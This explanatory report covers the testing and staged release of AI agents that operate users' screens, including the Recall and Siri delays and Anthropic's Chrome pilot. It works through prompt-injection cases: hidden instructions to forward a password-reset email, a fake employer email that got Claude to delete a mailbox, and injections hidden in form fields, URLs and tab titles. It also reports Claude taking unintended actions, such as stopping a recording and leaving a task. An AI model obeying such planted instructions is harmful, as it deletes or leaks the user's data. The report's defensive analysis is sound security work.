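# Safety testing and staged release of AI assistants that act on users' screens

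## How these assistants work, how they fail and how releases are staged

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software much as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. A user might type a request in ordinary language to find a flight within a budget, and the agent would open a browser, fill in the search form and go through the results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the open-source project OpenClaw have all released such assistants since late 2024.

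A chatbot's mistake usually affects only the text it writes. When an agent that controls the mouse makes the same mistake, it can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended money transfer, as Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Developers take two main precautions. First, they test the assistant before release, partly by red-teaming (deliberately attacking their own system to find its weaknesses), and often report the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Second, they release the assistant in stages, giving access to successively larger groups and continuing to test between stages.

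### From screenshot to click

The language model inside such an assistant never touches the computer. It takes in text and images and puts out text, and an ordinary program, running on the user's machine or on a server, turns that text into clicks. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of actions the model may ask for. Anthropic's current list has 17, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting.
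2. The model replies with an action, for example a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top.
3. The program moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the model picks the next action from what the picture shows.

The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for an action, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

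Google uses nearly the same cycle for its Gemini models and adds a check between the proposed action and the click. An internal safety system can allow the action, block it, or require the program to ask for confirmation, a pause in which the user approves or refuses a step such as a purchase or an outgoing message. Anthropic's current version lets the model request several actions in one reply, such as clicking on a field, typing into it and taking a screenshot. A program that asks for approval once per reply could carry out the whole sequence after a single approval, so Anthropic tells programmers to check before each action.

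The agent cannot see changes that happen between screenshots. If a window moves or a permission prompt appears after the model has chosen where to click, the click can land on something else. The model may also misjudge the coordinates, especially when the button is tiny or next to a similar one, or when the program has shrunk the screenshot and lost detail. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked, without checking. It suggests instructing Claude to take a screenshot after every step and state whether the step succeeded, which makes the agent slower.

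Instead of using pictures of the screen, an agent that works inside a browser can read the page's code, which has a separate entry for each field and button, or the accessibility data that screen readers for blind people use. "The button labelled Send" is a much more precise target than a point on an image, so misclicks should be rarer. But a page's code can contain text the browser never displays, and an agent that reads the code reads that text too.

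### Connectors, browser, desktop

Assistants often have faster ways to complete a task than operating the screen. Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, tries three methods in order, according to Anthropic's help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. It first looks for a connector, a direct software link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there is none, it works in a browser. It takes control of the desktop and clicks through the applications on the user's machine only as a last resort.

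A connector lets the assistant fetch a day's Slack messages in seconds, without the risk of a misclick. It limits the assistant to one service, but a single command there can search a whole mailbox or message a whole department. Chen and colleagues write that higher-level commands often leave a better record than clicks do, but each command carries more authority, so a mistake does more harm. They add that a click can be just as dangerous if it confirms a deletion.

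An assistant that uses a browser can reach almost any website. In the user's everyday browser, it can also reach every account the user is signed in to, and it has this access while it reads pages that strangers wrote.

Desktop control exposes users to the most risk. Cowork takes screenshots to navigate, and Anthropic cautions that Claude can see anything visible in them, including other people's private information. Claude works directly in the user's applications, without a sandbox (a sealed-off area) to contain its mistakes. Cowork asks permission before it enters each application, blocks trading and cryptocurrency applications by default and lets users block others. These limits can fail. Anthropic gives the example of Claude clicking a link in an email application, which may open Chrome even though the user never gave permission for Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing that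 window but cannot stop it from opening.

Programmers who build on the same models get different advice from Anthropic and Google, which both tell them to run the agent in an isolated virtual machine (a separate simulated computer) or a similar container, so that its mistakes do not affect the real computer. The office worker using Cowork on a laptop has no such barrier, which is hard to avoid because the assistant needs the laptop's files and accounts to be useful.

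### Three ways to fail at answering meeting requests

When a user asks an assistant to answer meeting requests, the assistant has to read each invitation, compare it with the calendar and send a reply.

One of the invitations comes from a stranger and ends with an instruction in white text, invisible to the user, to forward the latest password-reset email to an outside address. If the assistant does so, it has fallen for a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that an assistant obeys as if its user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term after an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes the weakness to the fact that a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or fragments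 of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the stranger's.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model directly into breaking its own rules. The user causes the trouble in a jailbreak but is the victim of a prompt injection that arrives by email. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a problem of embarrassing chatbot answers.

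Now suppose every invitation is genuine. The weekly team meeting clashes with a one-off call, and the assistant tries to decline one meeting but picks the option that cancels the whole series for everyone. This is an unintended action, meaning a harmful or unwanted step that the assistant takes although nobody has attacked it and the user's request was harmless. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the same category as harm from an agent that tries to fulfil a benign request in a way the user did not intend. A filter that looks for hidden instructions does not help here because there are none to find.

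Data exposure occurs when private information on the screen or in connected accounts reaches someone who should not have it. It can happen by accident. An assistant might schedule every meeting correctly but tell a client that the user cannot meet on Thursday at three because of a hospital appointment. Many attackers also try to cause data exposure, and the forwarded password email counts as both prompt injection and data exposure. Counting failures by cause will therefore give different totals from counting them by result.

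### Why the number of attempts matters

Testers measure resistance to prompt injection by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the assistant do what the attacker wants, for a stated number of attempts. A rate without the number of attempts is close to meaningless. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the attacker gets through at least once with probability

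1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attack on an assistant has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The chance is slightly better than even after 69 attempts. To keep it to 1% over 100 attempts, a developer would need to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about one in 10,000.

Willison dismisses commercial filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, calling that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security. If 5% of attacks get through, an attacker who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

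Real attempts are not independent. An assistant that ignores a hidden instruction today will often ignore the same instruction tomorrow, so the formula overestimates what an attacker gains by repeating a message, though it underestimates what one gains by studying each refusal and rewriting the message. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which attackers who adapted this way got past 12 published defences. The original reports for most of those defences gave attack success rates near zero. If an attacker sends one message to 100,000 inboxes at a 1% success rate, the average number of victims is 1,000 whether or not the attempts are independent.

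Similar arithmetic applies to errors that occur without an attack. An assistant that answers 20 meeting requests a day over 250 working days answers 5,000 a year. If it mishandles one in a thousand, its user can expect about five bad replies a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of a bad reply.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Even if no filter catches every attack, a developer can limit what a successful attack achieves. Willison argues that data theft needs three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The untrusted content supplies the instruction, the access supplies the data, and the outside channel carries the data away, so the theft fails if any one is missing. An email assistant has all three, since anyone can write to the inbox, the inbox contains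 private messages, and the assistant can send mail. An assistant can also leak stolen text without sending an email, by putting the text in the web address of an image it loads or a link it shows the user to click.

Willison's advice to users is to avoid the combination entirely. But the trifecta covers only theft, as he himself acknowledges. An injected instruction to wipe the calendar sends no data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it to cover such cases, with three properties:

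- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state (alter, delete or create something) or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three in a single session. If a task needs all three and cannot be split into separate sessions, the agent should at least be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable form of validation. The limit applies per session because a new session starts with a fresh context, the working text from which the model acts, and so leaves any injected instruction behind. Memory weakens this protection because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, malicious text can enter an agent's memory and resurface later.

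Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that faces an attack much like the one above. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, remove B by giving it no sensitive data or systems, for instance in a test environment, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. For answering meeting requests, removing B defeats the purpose, and removing A fails if a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's invitation. Restricting C looks like the most practical option, though the user has to read every reply to a new contact. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it can browse the open web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it enters internal systems.

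Limits of this kind withstand repeated attacks better than filters do. A filter lets some fraction of attacks through, and even if that fraction is small, the chance that at least one attack succeeds becomes large after many attempts. If the assistant cannot send mail to strangers, repeated attempts to make it do so will fail unless the restriction has a bug.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram marked every combination of two properties as "safe". He argued that an agent that takes untrusted input and has the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B was meant to include access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B could change only things that do not matter to the user's security. Willison records that Meta still replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's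 explanation resolves the objection, but it leaves developers to decide which systems are sensitive, and some might not include a shared calendar.

The rule offers less protection when an assistant controls a whole desktop. Such an assistant reads whatever appears on the screen, can reach whatever the user has open and can click on any of it, so it has all three properties almost by definition. Unless the developer closes off part of the desktop, the only safeguard left is supervision, which in practice mostly means asking the user to confirm actions. Meta concedes that a user may approve a warning blindly, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that prompts people click through create an illusion of oversight. The rule also does not claim to prevent the agent's own mistakes, so an assistant that reads only trusted mail can still cancel the wrong series of meetings.

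### Stages and levers

A release usually passes through some or all of five stages. Staff use the assistant first, followed by invited testers from outside the company. The third stage is a research preview, an early and usually limited release labelled as experimental. The developer expects to learn about faults from it. A beta is wider and more stable but still carries warnings, and general availability opens the product to everyone it is meant for.

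Companies use these names loosely. Google labels its computer-use tool for programmers a "Preview" and warns that it may contain errors and security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Cowork* announced a research preview for Max subscribers who had a Mac, with a waitlist for others. Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* reported the later addition of desktop control, also as a research preview, for Pro and Max subscribers. By November 2026 Anthropic was calling desktop control a beta and also offering it on Windows. Programmers could use the current version of the underlying tool without the special beta setting that earlier versions required, so the same ability can be at different stages for different customers.

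A release's settings matter more than its label. A developer can vary who gets access and in which countries, which applications and websites the assistant may enter, how often it must stop for confirmation, and how well it is isolated from the rest of the computer. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes a preview in which the company tightly restricted nearly all of these. The preview was of Actions in Edge, an opt-in feature that lets Microsoft's Copilot assistant operate the Edge browser, and was intended for a small set of users and researchers who understood the risks. By default, the assistant could enter only websites on a list chosen by Microsoft, though users could add others or require their approval for every site. It stopped for permission when it reached email, banking or health pages. A second model checked for signs that the assistant had strayed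 from its task and, if it had, asked the user whether to continue. The assistant could not use saved passwords, download files, open other applications or give a website access to the camera.

Microsoft was still testing two safeguards. One marks web content so that the model can better separate it from the user's instructions, and the other monitors the model's internals for signs of drift after it has read outside material. The company promised to report on how both performed.

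These controls also let a developer expand one part of a release while keeping another limited, for example by admitting ten times as many users but keeping the list of allowed websites short. This makes a staged release more flexible than opening everything on one date, but also harder for outsiders to judge.

A preview can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss, partly because some faults are too rare to show up without heavy use. Suppose testers run 1,000 ordinary tasks and see no harmful action. At the usual 95% confidence, they can conclude only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because an assistant with that rate would complete 1,000 tasks without a harmful action about one time in twenty. If 10,000 people then each give the assistant ten tasks a week, a rate of 0.3% would produce about 300 harmful actions a week.

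Early users also try tasks that no tester thought of. Microsoft asked its users to report what they tried and which new risks they met. Anthropic said it released Cowork early to learn what people would use it for, and that it expected to find ways to make it safer. Laboratory tests are also poorly suited to showing whether people still read confirmation prompts after seeing dozens in a day.

Developers probably learn less about attackers from a small preview, because criminals have little reason to write hidden instructions for an assistant that hardly anyone uses. So a few months without incident may mean only that nobody has tried an attack. The volunteers are also unrepresentative, since people who sign up for an experimental browser feature and read its warnings are likely to check confirmations more carefully than the public who use it later.

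This learning requires users to stay attentive and take on risk. Microsoft told its users to be vigilant whenever they browsed with the feature on. Anthropic advises Cowork's users to close sensitive files before they start, monitor Claude's work and keep the assistant away from banking, medical and legal matters, which excludes many of the tasks people might want an assistant to do. When something goes wrong, users are the ones who lose money or files. Some of the risk also falls on people who never agreed to take part, including colleagues whose meetings disappear and everyone whose messages are in the inbox.

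## Microsoft's Recall and Apple's Siri: announced, then held back

In May and June 2024, Microsoft and Apple each announced a feature that would read whatever was on the user's screen. Microsoft then delayed its feature for ten months, and Apple delayed its own for more than two years. Microsoft's feature, Recall, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search the pictures later. It never clicks or types, so nearly all of its risk is data exposure. Apple's planned version of Siri, its voice assistant, was also meant to act inside other apps.

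### What Recall kept

Microsoft introduced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs, laptops with a chip for running AI models. Recall would save pictures of the screen, so that someone who remembered seeing a chart, but not where, could describe it in ordinary words and find the moment it had appeared. Microsoft said in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that the laptop would store and analyse the pictures itself and send none of them to the company. All buyers were to get a preview of Recall on 18 June.

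Microsoft often releases new Windows features first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to try unfinished versions, but it planned to skip that step with Recall. According to Directions on Microsoft (2024), a firm that analyses the company's products, the app had received little or no external testing because Microsoft wanted to surprise people on launch day.

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont obtained the software before its launch and described what he found in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, which Willison (2024) linked to on 1 June. After each screenshot, the laptop extracted the words on the screen and saved them as plain text in a database in the user's own folder. Beaumont could open that database from another account on the same machine, and he wrote that this did not require administrator rights. Several days of work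 took up about 90 kilobytes. If "several" means five, three months would take up about 1.6 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photos and would take seconds to steal.

Microsoft had stressed that the data was encrypted. Beaumont pointed out that Windows decrypts a disk for whoever is logged in and for every program that person runs, so the encryption helped only if someone stole the laptop. Criminals more often use infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords from thousands of machines for resale. Beaumont ran a common infostealer on his test machine with Microsoft's security software switched on. The software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the infostealer had taken his Recall data.

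The database also kept messages after users had deleted them or an app had deleted them automatically. Recall did not filter out financial information. It skipped private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser but recorded those in Google's Chrome. It was on by default, so a buyer had to click through options during setup to turn it off.

Recall can affect people who never chose to use it. A person who sends a disappearing message cannot control whether the recipient's laptop saves a screenshot of it. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screen capture of its window by default on Windows 11, and its developers named Recall as a reason. The browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard added similar protection that July.

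Beaumont had tested unreleased software on a machine without the required chip, and he withheld technical details to give Microsoft time to respond. These limits could have left some doubt about his results, but another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, soon published TotalRecall, a working tool that extracted the data, and the changes Microsoft then made addressed much of what Beaumont had described.

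### Withdrawal, redesign and return

Microsoft announced the first changes on 7 June. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs people in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before searching their history. Microsoft also encrypted the search database and said Windows would decrypt the pictures only when the user signed in. Microsoft still planned to release the preview on 18 June, but on 13 June it dropped that date and said Windows Insiders would get Recall first, "in the coming weeks".

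Microsoft held Recall back for more than five months. In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out a new design. Recall now processes screenshots and text inside an enclave, a region of memory that software running beneath Windows isolates from other programs and even from administrators. A security chip protects the encryption keys, which only code inside the enclave can use. When the user searches, Windows Hello verifies their identity, and the enclave releases only the data the search needs. The permission expires after a while, and Recall limits the rate of queries.

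Microsoft added a filter, on by default, to reduce the number of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers that Recall stores. It also let users remove Recall from Windows altogether.

According to the same post, Microsoft's own attack specialists spent months examining the design and trying to break in, and an outside firm did a separate review and penetration test. Microsoft did not name the firm or publish either group's findings, so outsiders could judge the redesign only by Microsoft's description until they had the software.

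At the beginning of November 2024, Microsoft postponed the preview again, to December, as heise online's *Recall* reported. Microsoft then released it on 22 November to the Dev Channel, a Windows Insider group for early versions, and announced it in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). The feature was off by default and required at least one biometric sign-in, according to Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers*.

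Insiders had Recall for five months before the wider release on 25 April 2025. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) announced the "general availability" of "Recall (preview)", two labels that normally describe different stages. The release was also narrower than "general availability" suggests, since users got Recall through an optional update and those in the European Economic Area had to wait, as Neowin's *Windows 11's flagship AI feature is now publicly available* (2025) reported.

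### Faults that a tester could have found in an afternoon

Most of what Beaumont reported took no special skill to find. A tester could have opened the database and seen that the text was readable, or signed in to a second account and tried to open the first user's file. They could also have run a common infostealer, deleted a message and then searched for it, or visited a bank's website and looked at what Recall had saved. These checks are quick and produce much the same result every time. Testing for prompt injection is harder because an attack may fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth.

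Microsoft tested Recall internally, but the findings it reported in June 2024 were about how people used the feature. Some preferred it to their browser history, some reviewed online courses with it, and some excluded apps they did not want it to capture. It is unclear whether nobody ran the security checks, or whether somebody ran them and Microsoft decided to go ahead anyway. More testing would have helped only if the checks had not been run. Beaumont asked the company to review the decisions that had led to this point as well as the software.

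Other objections were about the design, so testing the software would not have raised them. Privacy specialists told Beaumont they were extremely worried about households with domestic abuse. A controlling partner who knows the PIN could read weeks of someone's activity even if Recall worked as intended. The redesign only partly addresses that worry, because Windows accepts a PIN as a fallback after the user sets up Recall.

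Hagenah's second attack, in 2026, took far more expertise. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that he called the enclave "rock solid" and instead attacked the program that displays the results. That program runs outside the enclave. Once the user has signed in to Recall, malware running under the same account can insert code into the display program and request the decrypted pictures and text, without administrator rights. Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March, and on 3 April Microsoft closed the case, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented design.

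Microsoft has a point, since malware running as the user can generally do whatever the user can. But on an ordinary PC, malware can capture only what appears on the screen after it arrives. On a PC with Recall, it can also take earlier screenshots, as far back as the user has let Recall keep them. The redesign still makes theft harder than in June 2024, when copying one file was enough, because the thief now has to wait for the user to sign in. Hagenah also found that he could extract screenshots and delete Recall's data without a Windows Hello check. Microsoft's defence is weaker there, since both were supposed to require the sign-in.

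By October 2026 Microsoft was testing Context Vault, a milder alternative to Recall in which users add items by hand, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. This removes most of the risk but also most of the convenience, because people rarely save a page before they know they will need it.

### How Microsoft released features that act

Sixteen months after withdrawing Recall, Microsoft released Actions in Edge, the browser feature whose limits the previous section described. This time it started with a small group of volunteers and published the warnings itself. It told users that researchers, including its own security teams, had already used prompt injection to take control of early browsers of this kind. It also warned that without protections, attackers could easily steal data or carry out transactions.

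Microsoft also prevented the agent from opening the browser's settings pages or the window for choosing a file. If Edge's filter for scam and malware sites blocked a page, the agent could not click past the warning, although a person can. Microsoft said it could add a newly confirmed scam site to that filter within minutes and update a separate list of sites unsafe for the agent within hours.

Blocklists stop only sites that someone has already caught. A new malicious page works until it is caught, and a few hours is long enough to reach many users if the attacker has prepared the emails in advance. The default list of permitted sites closes most of this gap because a new page will not be on it. The list offers less protection on permitted sites where strangers can post, such as a shop with customer reviews or a discussion forum. On those sites, protection depends on the model, the filters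 that scan the page and the user's answers to the prompts.

Microsoft began testing agents on the Windows desktop at about the same time. An administrator had to turn on the setting, which Microsoft labelled experimental. The agent worked in a separate session under its own Windows account, with access to a limited set of the user's folders. Microsoft warned that malicious text in a document or on the screen could override the agent's instructions and lead it to send out data or install malware. A separate account makes it easier to limit an agent and to tell its actions from the user's, but an agent with access to the Documents folder can still leak the files there.

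Microsoft may have become more careful because of Recall, although a company has more obvious reasons to restrict an agent that can spend money. In both later releases, it described the safeguards in far more detail than the test results. It gave no attack success rate for Actions in Edge at launch, so prospective users could learn what the agent was barred from doing but not how often attacks succeeded.

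### Siri: from promise to beta

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple promised a Siri that would understand what was on the screen, draw on the user's messages, mail and photos, and act within and across apps. The older Siri mostly matched requests to a fixed set of commands. In Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT*, the head of the voice-software company PolyAI, who once worked on Siri's technology, connects that design with predictability and Apple's reluctance to take risks. A language model can interpret almost any request, but it is less predictable because it can also misinterpret what the user wants.

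Apple postponed the new features in March 2025, saying they would take longer than it had thought. PhoneArena's *Insider reveals what went down in Apple's ugly meeting* relays Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman's account of what happened inside the company. Senior executives met early that year, when the Siri project was about to slip again, and concluded that Apple had a leadership problem in AI. Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset, then took over Siri. The account is second-hand and is more about who was in charge than what was wrong with the software.

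In June 2026, Rockwell gave journalists Apple's explanation for the delay. During 2025, his team had added tool-calling, the ability to call outside functions and services, to a version of the existing Siri. He said this version worked but fell short of the experience Apple wanted, as TechRadar's *Apple avslöjar varför Siri AI försenades* reported. Apple was developing a second design at the same time, which went much deeper into Siri's architecture and required far more work, according to Macerkopf's *Apple verwarf eine fertige Siri und begann noch einmal von vorn* (2026).

 

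Apple set aside the working version of Siri and chose the redesign. Rockwell said the team "tore [Siri] to the ground" (quoted in Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). The redesigned Siri uses new models based on Google's Gemini.

Apple released the result, Siri AI, as a beta on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the promise. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026) lists screen awareness and actions in apps among the beta's features. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) found the underlying models well behind those of the leading AI companies, but considered Siri's access to the apps people already use an advantage no competitor could match.

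Apple left the European Union out of the release. It had also held back its first Apple Intelligence features there in 2024, arguing that the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, could compromise privacy and security by requiring Apple to open its systems to other companies' products. That kind of objection concerns what Apple would have to share with rivals, and is little evidence of how well Siri performed in tests.

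After the launch, Apple added another control that lets users put apps on an exclusion list. It came with iOS 27.2, which BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* (2026) dates to October. Siri cannot access data from apps on the list, and users may no longer be able to dictate an email in Mail, send a WhatsApp message by voice or ask about what an open app is showing.

Excluding a banking app keeps account details away from Siri even if Siri encounters a hidden instruction to retrieve them. But Siri has access to apps by default, so the setting protects only users who find it and think to exclude the right apps. It also applies to whole apps, so someone who wants Siri to read mail but never send it must allow both or neither. The same update lets Siri remember conversations from the past week, so any malicious text that enters its memory can do harm for longer.

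### Waiting for reliability and waiting for security

The evidence that security concerns delayed Recall is strong. Outside researchers demonstrated specific flaws, and Microsoft withdrew the launch within two weeks of Beaumont's post and rebuilt the parts the researchers had criticised. The cause of the later delay from June to November is less clear, since Microsoft cited both quality and security.

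The public evidence suggests that Apple held Siri back over its reliability, or more loosely its quality. Rockwell described a version that worked but was not good enough. He gave no failure rate, and a company has an incentive to attribute a delay to high standards. But the explanation is plausible, because small error rates compound when an assistant works across apps. If a request takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole request succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95^5).

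Security concerns may also have contributed to the delay. The Siri that Apple promised would have had all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta, as any email assistant does. Apple therefore had good reason to be cautious, but that is not evidence that caution caused the delay.

"Not good enough" can also cover very different failures. Failing to find a flight time is a nuisance, but if Siri texts the flight time to the wrong person, it has exposed data. Better models should reduce both kinds of failure, but they will not necessarily reduce prompt injection, and a more capable assistant can also complete more tasks for an attacker.

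### Acting through functions that apps declare

Siri AI acts mainly through functions that an app's developer has declared in advance, which Apple calls App Intents. A calendar app might declare one function for creating an event and another for declining an invitation, each with named fields for the date, the title and the people involved. The assistant chooses a function and fills in the fields, and the app runs it. Google's Gemini on Android can instead operate some apps through their screens.

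Like connectors, declared functions remove the risk of a misclick. They also limit what the assistant can do. If the developer has declared a function for declining one meeting but none for cancelling a series, the assistant cannot cancel the series through that app. An agent that clicks can use every button a person can, including ones nobody considered when deciding what to allow.

Declared functions also make confirmation work better. Before a "send" function runs, the phone can show the exact recipient and text, because both are in labelled fields. A program that supervises clicks gets only the position of the agent's next click and a picture of the screen, from which it has to work out that the button there sends a message.

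Testers also get a list of functions to work from. If forty apps have ten functions each, a company could test all 400 many times. But those functions form 160,000 ordered pairs, and a request that goes from an email to the calendar to a message uses three in a row. No company can test every such combination, but it can at least identify the ones that move private data into an outgoing message.

Prompt injection is still possible with declared functions. If a stranger's email contains instructions that lead the assistant to forward a password reset, a declared function will send it quickly and to exactly the address the attacker gave. Screen awareness adds another route for injection, because the assistant may read text from a web page or a chat that no declared function supplied. A developer can also declare a function that is too powerful, such as one that deletes every event matching a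 search.

The assistant also cannot use apps whose developers have not added support for this approach, or screens that developers left out of otherwise supported apps. Screen control does not have these gaps, which is a large part of its appeal to companies that do not own the operating system and cannot ask every developer to rebuild an app for them.

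## Anthropic: from a developer preview to control of the desktop

Anthropic does not own an operating system, so it trained Claude to operate apps through their existing screens. It offered this ability first to programmers, then to Chrome users, and finally to Mac and Windows users. Early in the Chrome release, it promised to widen access as its safeguards improved. It published some of its attack tests, so outsiders can partly check whether it kept that promise.

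### The case for starting early

Anthropic opened computer use to programmers in a public beta on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Anthropic, 2024) described the ability as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised starting with low-risk tasks. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) pointed out that programmers had to supply the computer themselves. They therefore also decided what Claude could access.

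Claude was not very good at using computers. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer software, the new model completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone, nearly twice the next-best system's score, and 22.0% when it could take more steps. People usually manage 70–75%. Claude also took unintended actions without being attacked. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, it clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording, and the footage was lost. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

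Anthropic used this weakness as an argument for releasing early. *Developing a computer use model* says that computer use mostly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has. The company had assessed the new model and kept it at AI Safety Level 2 on its own scale, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Later models might need Level 3 or 4 because they pose catastrophic risks, which computer use could make worse. Anthropic therefore judged it better to start dealing with safety problems while the stakes were low than to add computer use for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

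The argument is reasonable but limited. A model that fails at most of its user's tasks will probably also fail at many of an attacker's. But the safety levels concern catastrophes, and a model that is far from causing one can still forward a password-reset email to a stranger. The argument also covers only when to begin, not how quickly a developer should widen access afterwards, and each group of new customers makes the ability harder to withdraw.

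US and UK government safety institutes tested the model before its release. Anthropic's staff identified prompt injection as a risk, because a screenshot can contain text from the internet, and the company told programmers to take precautions. It did not publish an attack success rate. Most of the safeguards it described targeted misuse by users. For example, with a US election two weeks away, it steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites.

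### The Chrome pilot and the deleted mailbox

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic released an extension that let Claude operate the Chrome browser. The first 1,000 users were subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, who paid $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). The company's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* invited others to join a waitlist and asked for testers whose computers were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

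Before the pilot, Anthropic's testers attacked the extension with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, the testers wrote an email in the name of the user's employer, asking for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and saying that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude read it while processing the inbox, then deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation.

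The attack sent no data out of the mailbox, so Willison's lethal trifecta does not cover it, but Meta's Rule of Two does. After Anthropic added its safeguards, Claude identified the message as an apparent phishing attempt and did not act on it.

The extension had these safeguards at launch:

- Users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to each website.
- Claude asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. An experimental "autonomous mode" skipped many of these requests but kept some protection for the most sensitive actions.
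- Anthropic blocked whole categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated content.
- Classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text or actions into safe and suspicious, looked for hidden instructions and unusual requests for data. Anthropic had only begun to build and test the more advanced ones.
- New standing instructions told Claude how to handle sensitive data and requests for sensitive actions.

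With these in place, the attack success rate fell to 11.2%. Anthropic did not state how many times it ran each attack, but it probably ran at least some more than once, because no whole number of successes out of 123 gives 11.2% (13 would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%). At that rate, an attacker who sends six different messages has a slightly better than even chance that at least one will work, if the attempts are independent.

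Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode. Users who left confirmations on and read them had an extra chance to stop an attack, so the figure may overstate their risk.

The company also said that 11.2% was better than the result for its existing computer use tool, which programmers had been using for ten months. This meant that it was limiting the extension to 1,000 people while offering any programmer a tool that did worse on the same kind of test. However, programmers could run that tool on an isolated virtual machine, whereas the extension worked in a person's own browser.

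A second test used four types of attack that exist only in browsers. Attackers can hide instructions in form fields that appear in a page's code but not on the screen, or put them in a web address or the title of a tab. The new safeguards cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. A result of zero is weaker evidence when the set is small, and Anthropic did not give the set's size. The smallest set that could produce 35.7% has 14 attacks, of which five succeed. If the set was that small, the true rate with the new safeguards could still be as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic had also designed some of its safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks it had not thought of.

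Willison (2025) gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. The company said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before general availability and wanted to get the percentages "much closer to zero" before expanding access to the extension. It argued that laboratory tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the form malicious content takes.

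### From 1,000 testers to every Max subscriber

Three weeks later, on 16 September, Anthropic raised the number of users to 10,000. On 29 September it admitted all Max plan users still on the waitlist. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* for both dates describe new features but give no attack figures.

Some of those features also made users less likely to watch Claude work. From 16 September, Claude could continue a long job while the user looked at another tab. From 29 September, it could work across several tabs and send a notification when it needed permission, so that users could do something else. Anthropic also changed the default model twice, to Sonnet 4.5 in September and to the smaller, faster Haiku 4.5 on 15 October.

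On 24 November Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to all Max subscribers. This time it published new measurements and said the improvements had informed its decision to expand.

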